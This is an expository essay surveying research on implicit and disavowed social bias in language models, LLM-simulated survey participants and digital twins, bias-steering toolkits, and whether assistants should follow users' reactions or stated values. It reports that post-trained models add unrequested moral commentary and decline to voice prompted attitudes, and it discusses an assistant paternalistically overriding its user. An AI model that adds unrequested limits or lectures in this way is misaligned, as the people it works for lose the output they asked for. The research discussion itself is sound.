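*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared associations, self-reports and choices about altruism in 24 models. The models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" or "other-interest", rated how well altruistic statements described them, and chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 situations. Because the study tested altruism, its results are more relevant to this method than to social bias.

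The average association score was 0.87. Models rated themselves at 77.5 percent of the maximum for altruism but chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time. The correlation with choices was 0.22 for associations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.19 to 0.57, and 0.36 for self-reports. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

The association test was unlikely to predict anything. "Greedy" means self-interested, so a model can sort it correctly just by knowing the word, and 42 percent of the models scored above 0.9. Andric acknowledges that the scores reflect explicit semantic associations rather than unconscious attitudes.

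The gap between 77.5 and 65.6 percent is also less informative than it seems. One number comes from a seven-point rating scale and the other from a count of forced choices, so even a model that rates itself accurately could get different percentages on the two. Some of the choices are also debatable, such as one where a stranger is drowning and the selfish option is to wait for help, which may be sensible for a weak swimmer. A fairer test of self-knowledge would ask each model to predict its own choices in these situations.

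### Do language models predict people's IAT results?

If text contains the associations that the IAT detects, a model trained on text should help predict how people respond. *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, by Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, describes earlier evidence that it does. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues studied a model that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. The distances between words showed the same patterns as well-known IATs, including a preference for flowers over insects and a bias against typically Black names. Bhatia and Walasek later found that such distances correlated with people's IAT results at 0.36 and matched implicit attitudes better than explicit ones. So text seems to carry some associations that people don't report when asked.

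Porshnev and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, comparing 675 variants of language models with the response times of 802,070 people on the gender–career IAT. People would be expected to pair words faster when a model places them closer together. The average absolute correlation between closeness and response time was 0.46 for large language models and about 0.2 for simpler ones. But for the large models, people responded more slowly to words that were closer together, the opposite of what was expected.

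The researchers considered whether post-training had caused the reversal by reducing gender bias, but GloVe, an older model without such training, showed the same reversal. They also point out that people responded faster to names than to ordinary nouns, and that large models placed names at smaller distances. That would explain a strong correlation, but the effect they describe should produce one in the expected direction. Until someone explains the reversal, the 0.46 is not good evidence that large language models share people's gender bias.

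Even a correlation in the right direction would concern average response times to particular words, so it would not show that a model could predict which individuals have a stronger bias.

### Does "implicit" fit?

Calling a person's response "implicit" can mean that it is automatic, that the person is unaware of it, or that she doesn't endorse it. None of these meanings is easy to apply to a model.

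When a model answers without reasoning first, it performs roughly the same amount of computation for each word it writes, so it has no separate fast process for stereotypes and slow process for principles. Reasoning models come closer to that division, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower bias scores on some tests when models reason before answering.

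There is little evidence about whether models are aware of their biases. Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4 mostly failed to detect the bias when it checked its own responses. But the check looked for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A list that pairs Julia with weddings is none of these, so GPT-4 might not have flagged it even if it could recognize the stereotype.

The third meaning seems to fit best, since models do reject the stereotypes in words. Developers trained them to do so, but that alone doesn't make the rejection empty, because Frank also learned his egalitarian views from other people. The more important difference is that Frank's rejection leads him to reread Elena's application and would make him feel guilty if he found that he had treated her unfairly. GPT-3.5 labeled its sentence wrong when asked, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would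 have written a different sentence the next time.

Bai and colleagues use "implicit" only to describe their indirect way of measuring the association, and they warn against comparing their scores with people's IAT scores. Oldenhof and colleagues prefer "indirect", which is the better word because readers may assume from "implicit" that a model has a hidden reaction underneath its stated view, and a test of word choices can't show that it has one.

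Johnson's argument is a reason to keep comparing models with people. If bias can emerge from ordinary information processing, a person or a program can be biased without holding a hidden belief about women. But even if bias arises in the same way in both, that doesn't show that a model disavows its bias as a person can.

### An attitude, knowledge of stereotypes, or a trace of many writers

If an attitude is just a tendency to evaluate something favorably or unfavorably, a model that keeps recommending Black candidates for lower-status jobs may have one. But we would expect an attitude to persist when the wording changes slightly, and some of these associations don't. GPT-4 scored between 0.76 and 0.92 on three versions of the gender–career test, but only 0.17 when the researchers used synonyms. The synonyms may have been less closely tied to gender, or GPT-4 may have reproduced pairings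 from the many published articles that use the standard IAT words. The association of "black" with unpleasant words was much more stable, at 0.86 or higher in every version.

Another possibility is that the model knows its culture's stereotypes and uses them because the prompt provides nothing else to go on. A person who had to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" might choose Julia for the same reason and still think the stereotype foolish. Nosek and Hansen tested this explanation for people by measuring their cultural knowledge separately. Researchers could similarly have a model complete the list once with no further instructions, once as most people would, and once as it would if it rejected stereotypes. If the uninstructed answers closely matched those it attributed to most people, that would support the knowledge explanation.

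GPT-4's scores also vary by language, as they might if it had learned each culture's stereotypes. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores below 0.1 for gender and religion in French, lower than expected if French texts contain the usual stereotypes. The low scores could also be due to how well the test works in French.

Knowledge of stereotypes is a less satisfying explanation of the hiring results. An adviser who knows that employers favor White applicants has no good reason to favor them too. If GPT-4 favors them, its knowledge is influencing its recommendations, and applicants are no better off than if the bias had another source.

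The association may also be a statistical trace of many writers, and Porshnev and colleagues favor this account of what language models capture. This resembles the bias of crowds, since a large body of text can show a clear pattern even if no single writer holds the attitude it suggests. Such a pattern can also arise without a stereotype. In GloVe, "business" is closer to "family" than to "career", perhaps because people often write "family business".

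This explanation fits the evidence best, but it doesn't rule out the other two. It describes where an association came from, while "attitude" and "knowledge" describe what the model does with it. The model's disavowal may also be a trace, left by egalitarian writers and by the raters who preferred their views. In the Dutch study, all seven models rated Straattaal above standard Dutch when told to answer as someone who uses it, so one instruction could reverse an evaluation. It is hard to say which rating is the model's own.

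Someone choosing a model to help with hiring doesn't have to settle this. Suppose Frank's company wants to know whether a model would treat Elena fairly. It could give the model several hundred pairs of equally strong applications, swap the names in half of them, and count whom it recommends. The evidence from GPT-4 suggests that the count could be badly skewed even if the model scored perfectly on a questionnaire about equality and had an association score of zero.

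## Should a simulation of people include biases they disavow?

Suppose Frank's company is thinking of removing names from job applications and wants to know whether more women would get interviews. It could use a language model to simulate a thousand managers and compare how many women they shortlist with and without names on the applications. Researchers already run surveys and experiments on simulated people because it costs far less than recruiting real ones.

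The test is useful only if the simulated managers share Frank's bias. Suppose real managers open 60 percent of men's applications and 40 percent of equally good ones from women, but 50 percent of each when they can't see names. Removing names would then close a 20-point gap. Simulated managers who acted on their stated belief in equality would open 50 percent of each with or without names, and the company would conclude that removing names achieves nothing. Too much bias would also mislead the company. If the simulated managers opened 90 percent of men's applications and 10 percent of women's, removing names would seem to close an 80-point gap.

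The company therefore needs fidelity, meaning that the simulated managers closely match how real ones would behave. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for social science in general. Post-training that keeps a model from expressing prejudice is helpful in an assistant, but it can hinder research on prejudiced people.

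### Simulated people who are too agreeable

Lyman and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, each before and after post-training. Every prompt described a person with an opinion of some group, such as a Muslim who dislikes atheists, and the model had to write what that person would say about the group. A third of the prompts called for dislike, and before post-training the models wrote something negative in about a third of their responses. After post-training they did so in about 9 percent, even when instructed not to editorialize. Without that instruction, about 40 percent of the post-trained models' responses contained moral commentary, compared with 1 percent before post-training.

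These prompts concern open prejudice. The experiment shows that post-training can stop a model from expressing an attitude specified in its prompt. That is a problem for simulating Victor, who openly believes that women don't belong in engineering, but not necessarily for simulating Frank, who would never say that he dislikes women engineers.

The second experiment compared the models with real people. In an earlier survey, Americans had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Lyman and colleagues had the models do the same while playing 1,322 of the respondents, matched on age, gender, politics and social position. Post-trained models chose more positive and fewer negative words than people had, while the original models did the opposite. People were also harsher about Republicans than about Democrats. The original models reproduced that gap, and post-training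 shrank it.

But post-training also improved fidelity in some ways. It brought the models closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups, and most post-trained models stopped after four words, while most of the original models kept writing. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better for every study. Choosing a model without post-training is therefore not enough to make a simulation realistic.

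A digital twin, a model built to answer as one particular person would, might solve the problem because it draws on that person's own answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans, which they built by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 experiments with 164 outcomes, the people and their twins answered the same new questions, on topics such as politics, privacy and hiring by algorithm.

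The table compares the twins with simpler simulations. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the simulated and human answers, as a share of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when its human answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 therefore scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well a simulation captures which people give higher answers than others.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
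|---|---:|---:|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Even a perfect twin would not reach a correlation of 1, because people don't always answer the same way twice, but 0.20 is still low. Adding the 500 answers to the 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy.

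The correlation was lower still where one answer was more socially desirable than the others, and Peng and colleagues saw signs that the twins gave the desirable answer more often than people did. This is the mega-study's most relevant result for disavowed bias, though the experiments did not focus on prejudice. People already tend to lean toward the desirable answer on such questions. If the twins leaned further, their answers were probably further from how people behave than from what people say.

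Simulated conversation is similarly skewed. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models play groups of people in chatrooms. The chats were more positive and more repetitive than human ones. When the models invented their own characters, between 27 and 62 percent were professionals such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10 percent of the world's workers. Bian and colleagues attribute the positivity partly to post-training, which uses ratings from people who preferred positive answers. The characters' mix of occupations resembles the mix mentioned in books.

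### Errors in both directions

Models exaggerate human biases as well as understate them, so a researcher can't correct a simulation just by adding bias. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic human experiments on ten models. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54 percent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size, and overestimates were more common than underestimates.

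Simulations can also produce effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced a significant result in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none, depending on the model. Such a simulation could show discrimination in a company whose managers treat everyone alike.

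Larger models may not fix this. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) reports tests of 85 models of increasing size and 35 more capable models. Simulations of opinions and behavior generally improved with scale, but simulations of human biases such as risk aversion did not. In the mega-study, twins built on GPT-4.1 did slightly better overall than twins built on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

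### A biased person or a stereotype of a person

Researchers use "implicit bias" to describe both a simulated person's bias against other people, as when a simulated manager passes over women, and a simulated person who may be a stereotype of their own group, such as a woman who always takes the cautious option. Only the manager has something to disavow, because a cautious choice like leaving home before a flood doesn't violate any principle the woman holds.

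An experimenter can separate the manager's bias from stereotyping by choosing what to vary. She measures the bias by keeping the manager the same and changing the name on the application. To look for stereotyping, she keeps the situation the same and changes the simulated person's group.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had a model write 100 characters for each of several genders, races and political ideologies, and then had each character make a choice, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood. With GPT-4o, the characters' choices differed significantly by group in 11 of 12 tests. In one, 99 of 100 Asian characters followed official advice to stay away from a protest, and none of the Black or Native American characters did. When they instead described a choice and asked GPT-4o which group the person probably belonged to, it showed a significant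 bias in only one test.

Like Frank's, that contrast is between fair words and unfair actions, but they don't come from one person. GPT-4o gave the fair answers about groups, and characters it wrote made the unfair choices. Nobody asked the Asian characters whether they thought Asian people should obey officials.

Part of the difference also came from how the model wrote the characters. For the flood scenario, the researchers told the model to describe how likely each person would be to evacuate, so it predicted how a woman or a man would behave before the character made any choice. When the researchers left that instruction out, the gender and racial differences in evacuation disappeared. The characters' choices were also hard to reconcile with one another. On average, 73 percent of the characters defined by gender evacuated, but only 39 percent of those defined by politics did, even though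 people with any political views also have a gender.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to everyday life. They took activities from a national survey of how Americans spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each, with two reasonable options. Twenty characters from each group then chose between the options. If the groups didn't differ enough, the researchers could have the model write a new scenario, up to three times. The atlas contains 506 cases in which groups differed, from ordering lunch to caring for a feverish child.

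The atlas shows some recurring patterns, but not how often models stereotype people, because the team deliberately searched for such cases. Only 25 percent of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. When the researchers reran 306 cases with the same characters on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups usually ranked in the same order.

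In 48.6 percent of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice. That doesn't prove the model produces no variation within the group. If each character had a 95 percent chance of choosing an option, all 20 would choose it about 36 percent of the time. But real groups rarely come close to 95 percent agreement on something like a name tag. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points out that simulating more people doesn't help if they behave alike.

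The strongest reason to be careful about adding bias to a simulation is that it could harm the people being simulated. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish two risks of replacing people with models. The results may be scientifically invalid, and the models may systematically misrepresent certain groups as sources of knowledge, which the researchers call epistemic injustice. A city that relied on simulated residents instead of asking real ones might stop telling conservatives about its online services because the simulated conservatives all preferred paper. Real conservatives who would have used the website would then be worse off.

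The two kinds of bias can also combine. Suppose the company describes a simulated manager as a 60-year-old man, and the model has him reject women because it assumes that men his age do. The simulation then includes the bias against women that the company wanted, but it does so by stereotyping older men. If younger men, or women, were just as likely to have the bias, the simulation would also give it to the wrong managers.

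### Is it enough that a bias matches reality?

Li and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which group differences to keep. They argue as follows:

1. A simulation is helpful to the extent that it predicts reality.
2. In reality, people from different groups sometimes behave differently because of their experiences and values.
3. If a simulated difference doesn't match a real one, developers should reduce it, because it is both inaccurate and harmful.
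4. If it does match, how far to reduce it should depend on why someone is running the simulation and how they will use it.

For example, if women evacuate more than men, a simulation of a new disaster policy may need that difference to estimate how many people will leave. The rule also works for Frank's bias, although Li and colleagues didn't design it for that. A company that wants to forecast the effect of removing names should keep the bias, because the policy is meant to counteract it. If the same company used the simulated managers to choose real candidates, keeping the bias would only harm the women they rejected.

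The difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. Li and colleagues searched the research literature, wrote 23 predictions about how groups would differ, and kept the six that several studies supported. GPT-4o's characters differed in the predicted direction in all six. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison couldn't reveal differences that the model had made up, because researchers publish differences more readily than similarities.

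A simulation also has to match the size of a bias, not just its direction. The company's simulated managers, whose bias was exaggerated, favored men as real managers do, but the simulation overstated the policy's benefit by a factor of four. Li and colleagues describe the simulated differences as markedly amplified, but they also write that they couldn't compare sizes because the human studies used different situations. The amplification is easy to believe when 99 percent of one simulated group and none of another do the same thing. Confirming it for smaller differences would require testing people and models in the same situation.

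For a developer without such data, asking people whether a simulated difference looks realistic may not be a reliable substitute. In the atlas's study, 500 American adults saw pairs of cases and chose which one more urgently needed review. When several participants judged the same pair, they agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance.

Their explanations suggest one reason. Simulated women were more likely than simulated men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it was what a woman would do. Some participants used stereotypes to defend a result, and others rejected a result because it went against a stereotype. When simulated men called their children's caregivers more often than simulated women did, a participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more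 attentive.

Only 13 of the 451 explanations that Alexander and colleagues analyzed defended a difference by appealing to a stereotype, and only 9 rejected a difference because it contradicted a stereotype. Participants also had to say which of two cases was more pressing, so not choosing a case didn't mean they approved of it. Still, a developer who adjusted a simulation until it looked right to people like these would risk building their stereotypes into it.

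Alexander and colleagues therefore argue that realism is not a sufficient standard. They recommend checking how much people within each group differ, and asking whether group membership is a legitimate reason for the decision. Checking variation fits within Li's rule, since a simulated group whose members all act alike doesn't match reality even if its average does. The legitimacy test goes beyond that rule, and it is too strict for some simulations. A manager's reaction to a woman's name is not a legitimate reason to reject her, but a simulation that left out that reaction could not be used to test a policy against it.

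It is better to ask about legitimacy when someone uses the results, because a simulation's purpose can change after it is built. The company's human resources department might use the simulated managers to quickly rank real applicants, and the bias that made them useful for testing a policy would then affect people's careers. Developers could reduce this risk by releasing the simulation's results instead of the simulated managers, and by recording which biases they kept and why.

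### Setting the amount of bias

A researcher could set a model's biases instead of hoping it has the right ones. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) presents a toolkit for doing this with four biases that people show in classic experiments. The two social biases are trusting authorities too readily and going along with the crowd. The other two are confirmation bias, which is favoring evidence for what one already believes, and the framing effect, which is reacting differently to the same facts in different words.

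They first showed that descriptions alone are unreliable. Earlier research suggested that economists are less prone to framing effects than other people, so they told four models to play either an economist or a pharmacy shopkeeper. One model was more susceptible to these effects when playing the economist. The same description also led to different behavior in different models.

With CoBRA, the researcher chooses a level of bias from 0 to 4. The software then puts the simulated person through a classic experiment in which each question has five possible answers, scored from 4 for the most biased to 0 for the least. The score is the average of the answers, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one:

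bias score = 4 × P(most biased answer) + 3 × P(next) + 2 × P(middle) + 1 × P(next) + 0 × P(least biased answer)

If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 2.95. If the researcher asked for 2.6, the software reduces the bias a little and measures again until the score is close enough to that target.

The software can adjust the bias in three ways. It can tell the model to act with, say, 35 percent authority bias. It can retrain the model on biased and unbiased answers. Or it can change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For this, Liu and colleagues compare the activations when the model pretends to have the bias with those when it doesn't, which gives a direction v. They then add a multiple of that direction to the activations h while the model is answering:

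new h = h + λv

A larger λ makes the model more biased. Finding v took care because models often refuse instructions to be biased, and a naive comparison would pick up the refusal instead of the bias.

The controls mostly worked. Across four open models and eight experiments, the rank correlation between the settings and the resulting scores averaged between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the method. Settings the researchers chose in one experiment also carried over to a different experiment on the same bias. Results were weakest on a logic puzzle about confirmation bias, where the averages were between 0.43 and 0.75.

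CoBRA doesn't cover prejudice, but a researcher could extend it by showing simulated managers pairs of equally good applications from men and women, and adjusting the bias until the gap matched the 20 points found among real managers. This would control the amount of bias better than a description would, but it wouldn't determine how much each individual should have. If she gave every man over 50 a high setting, she would be stereotyping again, so the settings would have to vary among individuals as bias does in data on real people.

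A disavowed bias is harder to simulate. CoBRA currently measures bias through multiple-choice answers, some of which are statements of opinion, though Liu and colleagues note that it could also measure bias through behavior. Turning up a bias might change what a simulated manager says as well as what he does, so Frank would openly prefer men as well as shortlist them. To simulate Frank, the researcher would have to raise the bias in his choices while keeping his stated views egalitarian. This may be possible, since language models already reject stereotypes in words and follow them in some choices, but the CoBRA experiments did not try it.

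### Statements, quick choices and the gap within one person

A valid simulation of managers like Frank would have to match what they say, which is the easiest part to check because a questionnaire is enough. The simulation would also have to match their choices both when they are hurried and when they are not, since a policy may work by giving them more time.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the experiment, 1,648 people made decisions while chatting with a computer program. Some first had to keep track of complicated comparisons, such as which of several musicians earned half as much as another. For some of the decisions, this mental load made people more susceptible to framing and more inclined to stick with the status quo. When models read the same conversations and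 predicted each person's choices, their predictions showed the same increase in bias. Models from the GPT-4 family did better than GPT-5. None of the decisions involved social groups, but the results suggest that a model can simulate the effect of a demanding situation without being under any strain itself.

Matching statements and choices separately is still not enough. Suppose a simulation of a company's 100 managers gets both totals right: 80 say that women and men are equally suited to the job, and 30 favor men when in a hurry.

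| What managers say and do | Real managers | Simulated managers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Say women are equally suited, and choose fairly | 60 | 70 |
| Say women are equally suited, but favor men | 20 | 10 |
| Say men are better suited, but choose fairly | 10 | 0 |
| Say men are better suited, and favor men | 10 | 20 |

The company considers giving managers time to reread each application. If this removes the bias in everyone who disavows it and in nobody who endorses it, the number of real managers who favor men would fall from 30 to 10, but in the simulation it would fall only to 20. The simulation underestimates the benefit by half because it assigns the bias to the wrong people. A researcher would need to measure statements and choices in the same individuals to catch the error.

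Such data could also correct a simulation that is still imperfect. Hullman and colleagues recommend combining a small sample of real people with a larger simulated one. In a simple version, the researcher starts with the average for the real people and adjusts it by how much the large simulated sample differs from simulated versions of those same people:

estimate = real average + w × (simulated average in the large sample − simulated average for the same people)

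Suppose 400 real managers show a gap of 20 points, their simulated versions show 6, and 10,000 simulated managers show 5. With w = 1, the estimate is 20 + (5 − 6) = 19 points. The simulation understates the bias in both simulated averages, so the error cancels out.

The better the simulation tracks individuals, the fewer real people this method needs for a given precision. With the best choice of w and unlimited simulated data, the number needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between people and their simulated versions. That reduction is 4 percent at the mega-study's average correlation of 0.20 and would be 49 percent at a correlation of 0.7.

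The correction also works only if the data from real people records their behavior. If the 400 managers fill in a questionnaire about fairness instead of reviewing applications, the method will accurately estimate what managers say about fairness but again miss the bias they disavow.

A digital twin of Frank alone would need far more evidence than a simulated crowd. If he opens 60 of 100 men's applications and 40 of 100 women's, the 95 percent interval for his gap runs from about 6 to 34 points. With 20 applications of each kind and the same percentages, it runs from −10 to 50, so he might not favor men at all. The twins in the mega-study were built without such a record, from answers to questions about personality, abilities, finances and the like. Their answers were also closer to those of a model given only a person's demographics than to the person's own. A twin of Frank built that way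 might well favor men, but probably because the model predicts that for men like him, whether or not Frank himself favors them.

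## Should a personal assistant follow a user's reactions or stated values?

An inaccurate twin of Frank does little damage if researchers only study it, but a personal assistant acts for its user, so its mistakes affect that person. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The maker wants owners to enjoy the pantry for years and recommend it to their friends.

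The pantry works well in many ways. It never runs out of milk, and it orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But he can't resist Doritos, and before he had the pantry, he kept only a few small bags at home for that reason. Because he finishes every bag, the software orders larger ones, and then more of them, until he is eating far more Doritos than he wants to. This is an example of the inversion problem, because the software has learned what he eats without learning what he wants to eat.

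The owner's old shopping habits were also behavior, and they reflected his wishes much better than his eating did. He bought small bags because he knew he would overeat if he bought large ones. The pantry's maker doesn't have to choose between what people do and what they say, because some behavior, such as shopping for the week, is closer to a stated value than to a reaction.

### A host with three assistants

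Nora rents out a flat to travelers and usually answers requests within seconds. Over a year, she gets 100 requests from people of her own ethnic group and 100 from other people. The two groups have equally good reviews and similar plans. She accepts 80 requests from her own group and 60 from the other. Her written rules require a verified identity, decent reviews and no parties, and don't mention ethnicity. In each group, 75 requests meet these rules.

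Nora now wants software to answer for her, and she could have any of these assistants:

| Assistant | Own-group requests accepted | Out-group requests accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitates her quick decisions | 80 | 60 |
| Follows her written rules | 75 | 75 |
| Shows her the gap and asks | Depends on her answer | Depends on her answer |

The imitator would turn away at least 15 out-group guests who meet Nora's rules and accept at least 5 own-group guests who don't. A developer who measured success by agreement with Nora's past decisions would still rate the imitator above the rule-follower. The rule-follower treats the groups alike, but it would accept a guest with six dogs because Nora never thought to write a rule about dogs.

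The third assistant tells Nora that she accepted 80 and 60, and asks whether she wants to continue like that. She might say that she had no idea and wants her rules applied, or admit that she prefers guests of her own group. Or she might realize that she worries about explaining the flat's unreliable boiler to the other guests, many of whom write in languages she doesn't speak. A translated page of instructions would solve that problem, which neither of the other assistants would have revealed.

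People rarely notice a gap like Nora's when they decide one case at a time. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, gives the example of Amazon, which trained a hiring algorithm on its own past decisions. The algorithm revealed a gender bias that nobody had noticed in the separate decisions. Software that keeps a log of Nora's answers can reveal her gap in the same way, and a question every few months would take little of her time.

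### Why follow what the user says?

If Nora gave a human manager her rules and he turned away out-group guests because he had noticed that she often did, she could fairly complain that he had ignored her instructions. This is true even if her reaction is truly her own, because she is entitled to decide how someone acts in her name, and she does that by giving instructions.

Her rules can also correct her lapses. Morewedge and his colleagues describe a conflict between "wants", which are rewarding right away, and "shoulds", which are better in the long run. Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. Most smokers want to quit, but an algorithm trained on their purchases would infer that they like cigarettes. The way a choice is set up can also skew what an algorithm infers. People save more for retirement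 when the money comes from future raises than from present income, so an algorithm would infer opposite preferences from the two arrangements.

A common model of choice makes it hard for software to recognize a lapse at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that developers often assume people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose what is best for them but make random mistakes. For a choice between accepting and declining a guest, the model is

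P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βU))

Here U is how much better accepting is for Nora than declining, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. Her acceptance rates of 80 and 60 percent imply that βU is 1.39 for own-group guests and 0.41 for others. The software would therefore estimate that she gains more than three times as much from hosting her own group, whatever value β has. The model assumes all mistakes are random, so any steady gap counts as a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also err systematically, and that developers need better models of those errors.

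### Why not just follow what the user says?

Nora may have written her rules to look good. Guests and the rental company can read them on her listing, and a host who wanted to exclude people would be unlikely to say so there. If she didn't mean the rules, software that follows them isn't serving her reflective values. But a published rule is also a kind of promise. Guests who pay for her flat instead of another, or spend an evening writing to her, may rely on it whether or not she meant it.

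People can also be sincere but wrong about what they want. Morewedge and his colleagues favor giving more weight to stated preferences but oppose relying on them alone. People usually know what they decided intuitively, such as that these nachos are better than those, but not how they decided, so the general rules they write may leave out things that matter to them. The researchers suggest models that combine stated preferences with behavior, and experiments to find out when behavior is mere habit. In one such experiment, people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it 22 percent less afterward and reported greater well-being. The drop suggests that some of their earlier use had been habitual.

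People's reactions can reflect knowledge they have never stated as a rule. A host who has read a thousand messages may sense that one of them is a scam before she can say why. But such hunches depend on feedback, and Nora finds out how a stay went only if she accepted the guest. If she wrongly distrusts someone and declines, she never learns of the mistake. Her sense for scams is therefore more trustworthy than her unease about out-group guests, which she has had little chance to test.

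An assistant that overrides its user's reactions for her own good may also be paternalistic. For example, the pantry's owner might ask for a large bag of Doritos on the evening of a friend's funeral, and the assistant might remind him about his weight. His old rule and his new request conflict, and he stated both, so "follow what he says" doesn't settle what the assistant should do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about preferences in general, which come in layers, and it isn't obvious which layer has authority.

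The objection is strongest when the maker decides which of the owner's wishes count, and much weaker when the owner chose the limit himself and can change it. He might even want changes to take effect the next morning, so that he can't undo the limit with an open bag of snacks in front of him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant sometimes puts a person's values ahead of an immediate request, but shouldn't claim to know which option is best when a choice is hard. They don't say exactly how to combine these two principles, and one formula probably wouldn't work for both snacks and medical decisions.

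### What users engage with and what they say they want

Social media feeds already make choices on their users' behalf, and researchers have compared feeds based on each kind of data. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter conducted with 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like them.

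The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---:|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | 0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | 0.24 |
| User's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| User wants such tweets, all topics | 0.06 |
| User wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

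The algorithm did slightly better than a newest-first list at showing people what they said they wanted. It did worse only on politics, so the audit doesn't support a general claim that engagement is a bad guide to people's wishes.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets, keeping the ten that each user most wanted to see. These were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's choices. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer tweets by the other side, and hostility fell almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce echo chambers, or what Milli and colleagues call "in-group bias".

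The Facebook audits suggested the opposite for race, since users said they wanted posts from both groups about equally. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side is partly deliberate. That seems right, because few people think it wrong to prefer their own party. An assistant that follows stated values will therefore remove a bias only if its user disavows it. If Nora had written the rule "no tourists from the capital", the rule-follower would have been the most biased of her three assistants.

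The echo-chamber result is tentative. The algorithm had picked half of the tweets, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, which must have produced many ties, and the researchers broke them at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer showed users more from their own side. Users' feelings about either side after reading did not differ significantly between the original stated-preference feed and the algorithm's.

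A newer study compares several kinds of behavior with people's values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X, as Twitter is now called, about basic values such as tradition and caring for others. They then measured which values appeared in the posts available to each user and which posts the algorithm promoted. An average correlation above zero means that the posts tended to express values the user shared:

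| Posts | Correlation with the user's values |
|---|---:|
| From accounts the user follows | 0.30 |
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.15 |
| Reposted by the user (Democrats / Republicans) | 0.41 / 0.28 |
| Liked by the user (Democrats / Republicans) | 0.25 / 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user (Democrats / Republicans) | −0.07 / 0.06 |

X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think that people, especially Democrats, reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more of the same. If so, these users are acting on their values when they argue with a post, but the algorithm counts their objections as interest.

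The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 7 percent were replies, which would be around 65. They call for experiments to test the explanation. In a second sample, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.20) but matched Republicans' very slightly (0.04).

Still, the pattern is much like the one in the pantry example. People follow accounts whose values they share, just as the owner bought small bags. A developer who wants to learn from behavior could give more weight to choices people make in advance. For Nora, those might be the decisions she made at her desk with the whole request in front of her, if she made enough of them.

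### The guests have interests too

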